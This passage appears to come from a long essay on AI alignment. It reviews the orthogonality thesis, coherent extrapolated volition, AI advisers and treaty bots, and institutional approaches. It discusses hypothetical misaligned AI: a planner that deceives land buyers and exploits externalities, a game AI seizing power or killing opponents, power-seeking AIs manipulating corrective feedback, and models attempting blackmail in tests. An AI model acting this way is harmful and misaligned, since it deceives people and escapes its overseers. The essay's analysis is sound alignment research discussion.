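The planner knows when the collapse will come, so it can also profit by selling the fund's land beforehand to buyers who don't know. Greater intelligence makes this planner more dangerous, because one with a worse model would be unsure how much pumping the river could stand and might leave a margin for safety.

Now suppose the collapse costs the towns $500 million. The planner has predicted this figure correctly, but the cost is an externality because the fund doesn't pay it. The planner would choose moderate pumping if a court made the fund pay, or if its developers had told it to count the towns' losses as its own. Either one would save the river by changing which costs the planner counts, without teaching it anything new about rivers.

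Morari might answer that the planner isn't fully intelligent, since it knows about the damage and doesn't act accordingly. He says something similar about smokers, who know that smoking kills but have poorly integrated minds. But a smoker who wants to live is failing at something he wants, and better integration would correct that. It wouldn't change the planner, which already achieves every goal it was built to have. If "intelligent" means that an agent acts on other people's interests whether or not it shares them, Morari has included ethics in the definition, although he denies doing this.

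He has a better answer, that nobody can leave the planet the way a fund can leave a river. An AI that depends on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them has a good reason to keep them going, and some goals inherently involve such dependence. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, the blogger Lincoln Cannon (2010) asked whether an AI could succeed at making money or winning at chess if it destroyed what makes those pursuits possible. It presumably couldn't make money with nobody left to trade with, but a goal such as making paperclips doesn't require trading partners.

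To show that the dependence is permanent, Morari borrows the idea of computational irreducibility from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. The only way to predict some processes is to run them step by step, and he thinks weather and evolution are full of such processes. An AI could therefore never master its surroundings completely. Even if this is true, it shows only that the AI will always face things it can't fully predict, such as the weather, not that it will always need people, such as farmers.

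Morari also argues that no system can run a planet with a single goal. It has to divide its task into parts that will conflict, and it will need some way to balance them, which he regards as equivalent to ethics. He compares this to a company in which the sales and operations departments fight although both want profit. But companies settle such fights by asking what is most profitable. The towns would still lose their water even if the fund's planner balanced its pumping and land departments with great skill.

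### The orthogonality thesis and three routes to benevolence

The river planner illustrates the orthogonality thesis, which holds that great intelligence can serve almost any goal. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis and gave it its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He imagines an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

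The thesis is about what is possible. It doesn't imply that an AI will probably have terrible goals, and Bostrom adds that it doesn't imply developers would find it easy to give an AI whichever goal they like. But if the thesis is true, nobody can infer from an AI's intelligence that it is safe.

Hume's view of motivation would support the orthogonality thesis. If beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire, an AI could learn every fact about right and wrong and still keep counting grains of sand. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An AI might have other desires strong enough to override any belief, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs that would motivate it. Its design might even be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

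An intelligent AI would also have a reason to keep its goals. If its goal is to count sand and it considers becoming a philanthropist, it will predict that it would count less sand as a philanthropist and decide against the change. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. An AI might still change its goals in some cases, for example if it already wants to become more compassionate, or if it could get better deals by adopting a new goal that others can verify.

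In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman considered three ways that intelligence might make an AI benevolent. They found each one insufficient, or unlikely to work unless people deliberately design for it.

On the first route, an AI treats people well because it gains by doing so. This is the cooperation argument again, and it fails when people can no longer reward or punish the AI. In a talk, Fox used people's treatment of horses as an example. Lincoln Cannon objected that the animal rights movement is growing. That is true, but horses didn't bring this about by bargaining. Some people came to care about animals for their own sake, which would be a different route.

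The second possibility is that an AI acquires a lasting disposition to be kind. Bostrom's exception about verifiable goals suggests how this might happen. Suppose an AI is still weak and needs partners who don't trust it. It could rewrite itself so that it wants to keep its promises, and let them inspect the result. If the change were permanent, it would still keep its promises after becoming powerful. But this requires partners who are strong enough to be worth the sacrifice and able to inspect an AI's goals reliably. The AI must also be unable to fake the change or undo it later.

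Lastly, an AI might come to value human welfare for its own sake. Kant thought that people sometimes change in this way, at first being kind for their own advantage and later on principle. According to LessWrong, which cites Fox and Shulman, such a change is unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI, because an AI that replaced its current goals would usually achieve them less fully.

This last conclusion depends on what sort of mind the AI has. Fox and Shulman's general model was AIXI, an idealised agent that learns to predict its environment as well as possible and then chooses whatever brings it the most reward. AIXI cannot question its reward function, because nothing in its definition allows it to. People, by contrast, have conflicting desires and change their minds about what matters. Cannon argued that even existing computer programs have competing goals, and that a mind too rigid to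 adjust them might not deserve to be called superintelligent. He still agreed with Fox's practical advice to engineer benevolence carefully instead of waiting for it to appear.

### Whether an intelligent AI would question its goals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon developed this objection into an attack on the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and concludes that such an AI might pursue a goal that kills everyone. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think they use "intelligence" in different senses, which would make the argument invalid. The AI that escapes human control has general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The orthogonality thesis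 is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier solves problems within his orders, while a general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could win by acting off the board, for example by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon ask why a program capable of that would stop there. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go."

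One reply is that no such distinction is needed. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues that an AI needs only instrumental intelligence to pursue a dangerous goal, because instrumental intelligence is what makes it good at achieving goals. A superintelligent AI will certainly reflect on its instrumental goals, such as whether to acquire more electricity, since this helps it achieve its final goal. But that doesn't mean it will reflect on the final goal itself. A chess program might therefore reason about much more than chess without ever considering whether chess is worthwhile.

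Another reply accepts that the AI can have all the thoughts on the list. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter imagines a player who believes that the people around it are simulated and that it must win at Go to save the real humanity from torture. The player fully understands what honour and responsibility are, and it keeps playing. The example is slightly unfair, because the player has an ordinary moral motive and is only wrong about the facts. Still, it shows that someone can have a moral thought without being moved by it.

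Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could ask whether its goals are good, but it would have to judge them by values it already has. If it wants only to win at Go, it will judge that goal by how much it helps to win at Go, and approve of it. People get further because they have several values and can use some of them to criticise others. An AI with similarly mixed values might also change its mind, but nobody can say in advance that it would change for the better. Müller and Cannon admit that they may be wrong, and they think that AI with merely instrumental intelligence could still do very serious damage if people design or use it badly.

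The question of a standard would disappear if there were moral facts for an AI to discover. Moral realists believe there are. Some philosophers also hold internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it. If both views are true, and a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover the moral facts, it would have some motivation to act on them. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung rejects this objection to the orthogonality thesis. He predicts that a superintelligence with goals bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good it was at moral judgement.

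Even if realism and internalism are both true, they don't by themselves show that intelligence brings wisdom. A moral belief may motivate someone without motivating them enough to act on it. For example, a person can believe that eating meat is wrong and still eat it. Bostrom adds that an agent might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts fully.

A moral AI might not be good for people either. As *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out, neither philosophers nor ordinary people agree on which moral code is best, so nobody knows what an AI would conclude if it found the true one. Some defenders of the view are surprisingly unworried by this. Pearce finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want humans to exist in their present form, and suggests that it might rebuild a person as "a blissful smart angel". *The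 Superwisdom Thesis* describes superintelligence preserving humanity in "Self-Sustaining Isolated Societies". Müller and Cannon mention, without endorsing them, some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome.

An AI that replaced its intended aims, even with better ones, would not be aligned. That might be fine if the new aims really were better. But if an AI said that morality required something horrifying, people could not easily tell whether it had made a moral discovery or gone wrong.

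Diamandis takes a more practical line in Metatrends. He grants that the orthogonality thesis may be true in principle but says it isn't in practice, because developers don't pick at random from all possible minds. They train AI on human language and stories, then reward it for behaving well. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will accidentally build a sand-counter. But on this argument the good behaviour comes from training, and Diamandis says that nothing about alignment is automatic. His main example is Anthropic, an AI company that trained its models to stop attempting blackmail in tests. His view is much closer to Fox and Shulman's than the title of his post suggests. Dung also offers tentative reasons to expect the orthogonality thesis to hold for a superintelligence built with methods like today's, especially reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes.

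### Wisdom as a set of skills

An AI could perhaps learn wisdom separately from intelligence. In the 2026 opinion article *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Igor Grossmann, consider how this might work. They observe that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wise. They define wisdom as a set of abilities for dealing with intractable problems, which nobody can solve by calculating the best answer. For example, the values at stake may have no common scale, or the situation may be unlike anything seen before.

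People handle such problems partly with rules of thumb, but these often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice. Wise people are good at deciding which rule fits the case. Johnson and colleagues call this metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, and say it includes several skills. Intellectual humility means knowing the limits of one's knowledge, perspective seeking means drawing on several points of view, and viewpoint balancing means recognising and combining conflicting interests. Other skills are deferring to other people's expertise when needed, imagining different ways events could unfold, and noticing how one situation differs from another. One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better.

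Wisdom does not follow automatically from being good at mathematics or medicine. According to Johnson and colleagues, AI models often make up an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they have trouble judging their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. These details may date quickly as models change. The more lasting problem is that developers usually reward a model for its output and not for the reasoning behind it. A model can learn to say what a wise person would say without reasoning like one, and then it may fail in a situation where it has nothing to imitate.

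They suggest training a model first to recognise when a skill such as humility is called for, and then to use it properly. Developers could also ask the model for both a strategy and an answer, and reward it only when both are right. If these methods don't work, developers may have to change the design of the models. Testing would also be hard, because a test of wisdom has to describe a realistic situation in detail and judge the reasoning as well as the result.

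Johnson and colleagues think that a wise AI would be safer. It would recognize when a problem was beyond its abilities, and it might avoid an action that seemed harmful under any of several conflicting moral views. They suggest that developers should aim to give AI the right ways of reasoning instead of the "right" values, because people disagree about values and today's may be mistaken. Diamandis similarly hopes that an intelligent AI, unsure what ultimately matters, would avoid irreversible steps and keep humanity alive. But an AI behaves like this only if it is unsure about its goals. The fund's planner could be very humble about its forecasts and still have no doubt that it should make money.

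Most of the skills on the list would be useful to the planner. It would negotiate better if it understood the farmers' point of view, and it would lose less money if it knew when to consult a hydrologist. Only viewpoint balancing comes close to requiring concern for others, and even then the planner could take account of the farmers' interests without giving them any weight. Johnson and colleagues recognise that metacognition isn't the whole of wisdom, and that most psychological models also include concern for others and the common good. They offer a possible reason why metacognition and this concern go together in people. Someone who deals with the same partners repeatedly, or has a reputation to protect, may do best for himself by putting the common good first. An AI that no longer needed partners or a good reputation would lack that reason, however skilled it was at seeing other points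 of view.

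## The view that AI should come first and help people agree

People who want AI to come first expect developers to find a working method of AI alignment and then give AI modest aims, such as checking a forecast or drafting a contract. They don't expect AI to become good on its own. People could keep disagreeing about values for the time being, and use the AI to reason better, negotiate better and repair their institutions. For example, the water agencies on the Colorado could ask an AI to model the snowmelt without first agreeing on what the river is for, as long as the AI reported honestly and opened the gates only when someone told it to.

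The whole plan fails if AI alignment fails. People also disagree about how much an aligned AI should do. Some want it eventually to work out what humanity would want and act on the answer. Others want AI only to advise people and mediate between them, while people make the decisions.

### Working out what people would want

Programmers who write a fixed list of values into a very powerful AI may be stuck with their mistakes. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the ancient Greeks would have told such an AI to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. Indirect normativity tries to avoid this by having developers specify a procedure for finding out what the AI should aim at, and leaving the AI to carry it out. The best-known procedure, which MIRI still favours for the distant future, comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004).

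Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Handing Fred box A would respect his decision but not give him what he wants. His "volition" is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

The AI would estimate every living person's volition by modelling what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, the murder is not part of his volition. The AI would also model people as having "grown up farther together", because they form many of their views by living and arguing with others.

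The AI would then look for wishes that many of these improved people share. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how much to trust a prediction. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's wish is. "Muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only while he doesn't have one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people proved too unpredictable, it would stop and call a programmer.

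In Arbital's example, an AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would presumably object to that. It should not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings, since they would presumably go on disagreeing about those.

Yudkowsky called the procedure an "initial dynamic", whose main purpose is to find out what people would want in its place. The answer might be a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a judge who could stop a disaster could also stop moral progress. For example, an American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have said no because of interracial marriage.

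Nobody has built anything like this, and Yudkowsky warned that he was describing what he wanted, not how to make it. Arbital describes the goal as far too difficult for a first attempt, because it is open-ended and refers to itself, and even a phrase like "know more" needs interpretation. It recommends that the first highly capable AI instead be a "Task AGI", which carries out limited jobs that people give it. One of those jobs might make the world safe enough to try the harder goal later. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky doubted that unenhanced humans should try to implement his proposal, even with a long time to think about it.

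### AI as adviser, broker and enforcer

The incremental version requires much less of the AI. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, describe it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI will probably compress a hundred years of technological progress into about ten at some point this century. Governments would then have to make decisions about new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space much faster than they do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI to help with those decisions as early as possible.

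As an adviser, AI could check facts and arguments, point out attempts at manipulation, predict the effects of policies and perhaps help with ethics. It could earn trust through its track record. For instance, developers might train a model on data up to 2015, compare its predictions for 2016 with what happened, then add the 2016 data and repeat. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this method could be difficult and ineffective, but a forecaster can build a track record in other ways.

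AI could also help people find deals. People often miss a deal that would benefit them both because negotiating costs too much, or because one side would have to reveal something that weakens its position. Suppose a city would pay up to $600 for an acre-foot of water and a farm district would accept $400, but neither wants to reveal its figure first. Each could tell its figure to an AI delegate, and the two delegates could agree on $500, report only the price and forget everything else. If the district would accept no less than $700, they would report that no deal was possible. This keeps the other side from using a party's true figure against it, but a party can still lie to its own delegate. The district could say its minimum was $550 and hope for a better price.

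AI could also help to enforce agreements. All major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but it is hard to check that nobody is making them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest monitoring that reveals violations without exposing other secrets, and "treaty bots" that carry out an agreement on behalf of both sides. This addresses the disagreement over inspection that defeated the American offer in Bradley's speech. Governments would still have to agree that the inspecting AI was doing what its designers claimed, which rivals might find harder to verify than the contents of a warehouse. An automatically enforced treaty could also remain in force after everyone wants to end it, which is one form of lock-in.

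In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) focus more on the public than on negotiators. They want to measure the "will of humanity", which they define as everyone's final, considered preferences among possible futures. They imagine recording these preferences in a table with a row for each person and using them to steer governments and companies as well as AI. AI could improve the measurement by tailoring the discussion to each participant and making better use of people's limited attention. Better measurements could then guide better AI, which would improve the next round of discussion.

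Konya and colleagues want to know what real people conclude after deliberating, whereas in Yudkowsky's plan an AI would predict what improved versions of people would conclude. Real people can object when someone misunderstands them, but they can also be ignorant or hateful, which is why Yudkowsky wanted to improve them first.

### Why AI might have to come first

Much of the case for this order is that people may take too long to agree on values without AI's help. Ogburn thought that American law took half a century to catch up with industrial accidents. Yudkowsky points out that in 2004 many people could still remember when black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus. He suspects that people will one day look back with the same horror at something that seems normal today. If moral progress takes generations, agreeing on values first would mean delaying advanced AI for generations,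 and some developer probably won't wait. AI might speed up moral progress, though trials of AI mediation and persuasion offer only early evidence that it can.

An AI adviser can also be useful before people agree on much. For example, a farmer and a city engineer may want the same snowmelt forecast for opposite reasons.

Another hope is that people who can't agree on an answer can still agree on a method for finding it. Arbital gives the example of two scientists whose estimates of an electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would reject a compromise figure. But they could agree to program the AI with sound rules for weighing evidence, since each expects the evidence to prove him right. People with different religions might accept coherent extrapolated volition for the same reason, as long as the AI hasn't yet announced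 the result.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers are building a superintelligence and fear ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. He would ignore an instruction to obey the Qur'an, but he might accept advice to distrust his present opinions and ask what he and everyone else would think if they knew more. Yudkowsky argues that if this is the best advice they can give him, they should follow it themselves.

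The argument partly answers Bertrand Russell's worry about the kindness injections. People with bad values could choose a good procedure without first improving their values, provided they seriously suspect that they are wrong. Yudkowsky assumes that his terrorists have this suspicion, but in real life it may be the hardest condition to meet.

This view still requires people to agree beforehand, but on a procedure rather than on ultimate values. If the procedure is going to decide everything, people will argue about its details.

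### Whose wishes count, and what if they conflict

Someone has to decide whom the AI consults. Yudkowsky would count all living people. On Arbital, this includes small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, but excludes animals and the dead. A commenter there notes that the AI could instead weight people by their present influence, count everyone who has ever lived, or give future generations a say. The commenter adds that equal weights are an odd way to avoid conflict, because they would take most of the influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

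Choosing a method of extrapolation also involves a choice of values. Someone who learns a thousand new facts and then reflects on his character may end up with different values than if he had reflected first. Yudkowsky concedes the general point: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He also accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different results, each acceptable by its own standards.

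Yudkowsky replies that the procedure can correct its own mistakes. If improved humans would want chimpanzees to have a vote, they can give chimpanzees one in the next round. This works only if those who have votes would care about those who don't. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would be selfish enough to take away the votes of the other 20%. He sees no way to rule this out without taking over the world himself. He won't add a bill of rights, because he thinks that if he chose ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

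Arbital proposes a safety catch. The AI would also work out what the project's contributors would want, and let them approve or reject the result it derived from everyone's wishes, but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. If they rejected the second result, the AI would shut down. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, so it confirms the objection.

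The remaining defence is that every starting point involves a choice, and this one includes fewer of the programmers' opinions than a list of commandments would. It compares less well with courts and parliaments, which at least have to give reasons. Yudkowsky thought that showing people the AI's reasoning would harm them, because they should develop their own philosophies, so Fred would have to live with decisions made in the name of a better version of himself, whom he could never question.

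Even if the right people are included, their wishes may not converge. Arbital answers that the AI should do nothing where people would still disagree, and that if they seemed to agree on nothing, the programmers had probably defined the procedure badly. This is reasonable for paperclips and pizza. But in the river example, improved farmers and improved city residents might all want the water to keep flowing and still disagree about who should give some up. If the AI leaves that dispute alone, the farmers with the oldest legal rights keep their advantage. The commenter makes a similar point about a new world dictator who wants to be fair. He could divide all resources equally or leave everything as it is, and people would have good reason to object to either.

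A rule for compromise can also look fair at first and still go wrong. Suppose an AI looks for a bargain among people's wishes and, if it finds none, follows one person chosen at random. Suppose also that 99% of people want a heaven for everyone, worth 1 to each ordinary person, while 1% want to create a hell for the rest, worth −100. If no bargain is found, an ordinary person can expect 0.99 − 1.00, or −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The majority would therefore do better to give the 1% all the resources in the world in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing the problem and agrees that it rules out this kind of bargaining.

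Konya and colleagues also need a rule for turning billions of preferences into one decision, and they say they take no firm position on which rule is right. They do suggest that a system affecting only one area should usually answer to the people it affects. This shrinks the problem, but people within a single area, such as a river basin, can still disagree strongly.

### Philosophical questions

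These are philosophical questions, and perhaps AI could answer them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, doubts that this will be easy. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and that people find those questions hard. One solution he considers is to solve all the important ones in advance and program the answers into the AI, which would be an especially demanding form of aligning first.

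Anyone who wants to leave these questions to AI has to explain how people would know whether its answers were good. People can check an AI's forecast of a reservoir's level by waiting and measuring it, and they can check a mathematical proof line by line. But no measurement could show whether people who don't yet exist matter as much as people alive today. Developers can reward correct forecasts, but in ethics they may reward whatever sounds convincing to the people who grade the answers. Companies also have stronger commercial reasons to automate chemistry than moral philosophy. AI could therefore give people far more power over the future before it gives them better ideas about how to use that power.

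MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that if AI builds up a good record on questions people can check, people might come to trust it on questions they can't. But people could extend that trust to subjects where the AI is less skilled. For example, an AI that had been right about a thousand reservoirs would sound authoritative about justice, even if its judgment there was poor.

Optimists have two main replies. One is that AI might learn philosophy as it learns other things, from what philosophers have written and from people's judgements of its arguments. The other is that if AI were bad at philosophy, people would notice and refuse to let it decide. The second reply is strongest if the AI is an adviser that has no aims of its own and waits for people to choose. It is weaker if governments are competing and the cautious ones fall behind, or if the AI can write a persuasive defence of a bad conclusion.

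People must also know which questions to ask. Forethought's interview with Wei Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, discusses "illegible problems", meaning extremely important problems that hardly anyone has noticed. An obedient AI adviser might never mention them unless asked.

### Who gets the AI first

Even if all of this works and an aligned AI could give excellent advice about fairness, its owner might prefer advice on winning an election or a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company before superintelligence exists. The rest of the world could not then ask a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the people who had seized power would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger will probably arise earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since a takeover is easier with the help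 of powerful people.

Well-meaning leaders may also ignore good advice. Officials can already consult impartial experts, yet they often choose advisers for loyalty or personal ties. An AI could flatter them just as a human adviser can. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance how an AI should respond to such leaders, for example by refusing to help with an extreme grab for power even when it is legal. They also want to widen access to AI advice and teach civil servants to use it before a crisis.

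They therefore reject the plan of aligning superintelligence first and leaving every other problem to it. That plan makes sense for some problems. If AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people can, there is less point in paying people to search for them today. But a treaty can take years to negotiate however clever the advisers are, and some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win.

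The United States and China could promise now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources and a 20% chance of getting all of them are worth the same on average, but most governments would much rather have the guarantee. Once one country has won, it has little reason to make the promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could help make such promises binding. But the AI would have to be ready, and both governments would have to trust it, before either was clearly ahead.

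## The view that AI and institutions must adapt together

The views described so far put human agreement, greater intelligence or a reliable AI first. Other people doubt that anyone will ever finish agreeing on values or aligning AI, so they reject the choice between "before" and "after". They think safety depends on institutions that work while people disagree and that change along with the technology. For example, the Colorado's water users might let an AI control one set of gates for a season and then decide whether to give it more, provided they could still take back control.

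### Living with disagreement

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition assumes that people's wishes would have much in common if they knew more and thought longer. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, call the underlying idea the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people who have enough time and information, and are free from bias and coercion, would eventually reach the same conclusions. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but the opinions are their own.

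Leibo and colleagues treat the Axiom of Rational Convergence as optional, much as mathematicians treat Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Accepting Euclid's axiom gives the geometry of a flat plane, and replacing it can give the geometry of a sphere. Both are consistent, but plane geometry will mislead a navigator. Leibo and colleagues think the convergence axiom will similarly mislead AI developers, because many real disagreements have persisted despite extensive education and discussion.

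Their alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt from many different pieces. Communities keep their own beliefs, while conventions, courts and legislatures stitch them together. These arrangements can last even when many people dislike the rules. People who lose a lawsuit may obey the judge because they accept the court's authority. Others obey because the state forces them, as the US government did when it enforced school desegregation after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Powerful people may support a system because they profit from it, and many people follow the rules out of habit. Society can function as long as enough people act as if they agreed.

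Leibo and colleagues draw four design principles from this. Developers should give an AI much more information about its situation, since a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be out of place in technical support. Communities should be able to adapt their AI to their own norms, within limits that the wider society sets. The AI should keep learning from approval and disapproval after its release. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over it, an arrangement called polycentric governance.

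They expect some AIs, like some people, to seek power, and they worry most that one of them, or a small coalition, might get so much power that nobody else could restrain it. They would therefore rather strengthen the restraints than rely on removing the desire for power from every AI. But a powerful AI might manipulate the feedback that is supposed to correct it, so they propose building decentralised feedback that gets stronger when someone tries to manipulate it. This would certainly help, but they don't explain how to build it.

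They also take their scepticism too far when they argue that even what counts as a fact depends on a community's norms. Their approach needs a distinction they draw later, between disagreements that better information might resolve and those it can't. Farmers and city engineers can argue for decades about who deserves the water, but unless they accept the same reading of the reservoir gauge, no court can tell whether either side has broken the rules.

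### Fair procedures and better institutions

If people go on disagreeing, someone still has to decide what an AI should do. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) reject two common answers, that AI should do what people intend and that it should be "helpful, honest and harmless", arguing that neither gives enough guidance when an AI works in many settings and affects several parties. For example, an AI could help the Metropolitan Water District by harming Imperial's farmers, and an instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't specify whose interests to put first.

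One proposal is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Gabriel argues that such principles can meet a standard of public justification, which roughly means that people can defend them to everyone who must live with them. The principles can also vary with context, so a hospital's AI and an irrigation district's AI need not follow the same ones.

An AI with fair principles may still work for an institution with bad incentives. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want to align AI and institutions at the same time. The "stack" runs from individual users through AI systems and companies to markets and governments, and people's values get distorted on the way up. For example, someone joins a social network because she wants friends. The network counts daily active users, its advertisers count views and its investors look at quarterly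 revenue, so eventually nobody pays attention to whether she makes friends.

People may also find it hard to express what they want as a group. Parents and voters argue about how to raise test scores, and nobody offers them a policy for producing creative or well-rounded citizens. Even when they notice a problem, changing the rules can take years or decades.

Edelman and colleagues partly blame the way economists and AI developers represent values. A ranking of someone's preferences shows that she keeps scrolling, but not whether she is glad she does. A written instruction such as "be helpful" leaves unclear whether an AI should answer a student's take-home exam. Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value" that also represent why people value something and how it relates to their other values. Such a model could distinguish a lasting value from an addiction or a political slogan.

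Their main example is a study by Klingefjord and colleagues, who asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The researchers used a language model to interview each participant about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some who began by saying the Bible forbids abortion ended up wanting the girl to have a chance to consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" and used it to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

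This is encouraging because it suggests people can accept a procedure whose result they didn't choose. But the losers gave up only some influence over a chatbot's reply. A farmer who loses his water has a much stronger reason to call the process unfair. The researchers also decided what counted as a value. A devout participant might object that the Biblical prohibition was her value, and that the interview had talked her out of it.

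Edelman and colleagues want to reform markets and governments along similar lines. An AI intermediary could bargain for thousands of consumers and pay companies according to how much their products improved customers' lives. AI representatives could defend citizens when a company's AI obtained permits for a project before the people it would displace had time to respond. In a table comparing their approach with its rivals, Edelman and colleagues concede that it is "still mostly theoretical" and has few implementations. An AI representative would also have to be aligned with the people it represented, so this plan depends on a working method of AI alignment almost as much as putting AI first does.

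### Whether slow adoption gives people time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more relaxed about timing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and the spread of those products through society. Invention may be fast, but spread usually takes decades because people have to change their habits and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power, for example, barely affected American productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

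Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting existing diagnoses. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now two years old, so they are weak evidence of how people use AI today.

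If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will have decades to adapt to AI's effects on the economy. But in a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that misuse can come sooner, because attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. They also estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best systems.

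They therefore recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could, for example, screen orders for synthetic biology materials and help hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their computer systems. Having plenty of time to adapt helps little unless governments use it to take such measures. Building resilience requires many decision-makers to cooperate, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has so far done little of this work.

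The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the prediction itself. It argues against the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress faces strict speed limits, and that people can control AI safely without aligning it. The last claim may matter most, because if people cannot control an unaligned AI, slow adoption only postpones the danger.

### Why nobody may finish aligning AI

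In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence gives the most systematic argument against treating alignment as something to finish first. He argues that alignment has no fixed target, that nobody can guarantee it in general, and that aligned AIs can still produce a badly functioning society. He uses "alignment" broadly, to include human values as well as the intentions of an AI's operators.

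Großmann argues that it is hard to recognise a misaligned AI by the harm it does. In Großmann's example, an AI invents the design behind today's language models in the year 2000. People at the time would reasonably have considered it aligned. If language models later caused a disaster, judging the AI by its results would make it misaligned decades after it acted. Courts avoid this mistake in negligence cases by asking what someone could have known at the time.

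People can instead choose the target in advance, but they have to choose between conflicting values, find out what people want and predict the results of the AI's actions. Their values may also change. Views on sexuality and acceptable speech have changed greatly within decades, and AI may itself cause similar changes, which Großmann calls "performative target shift".

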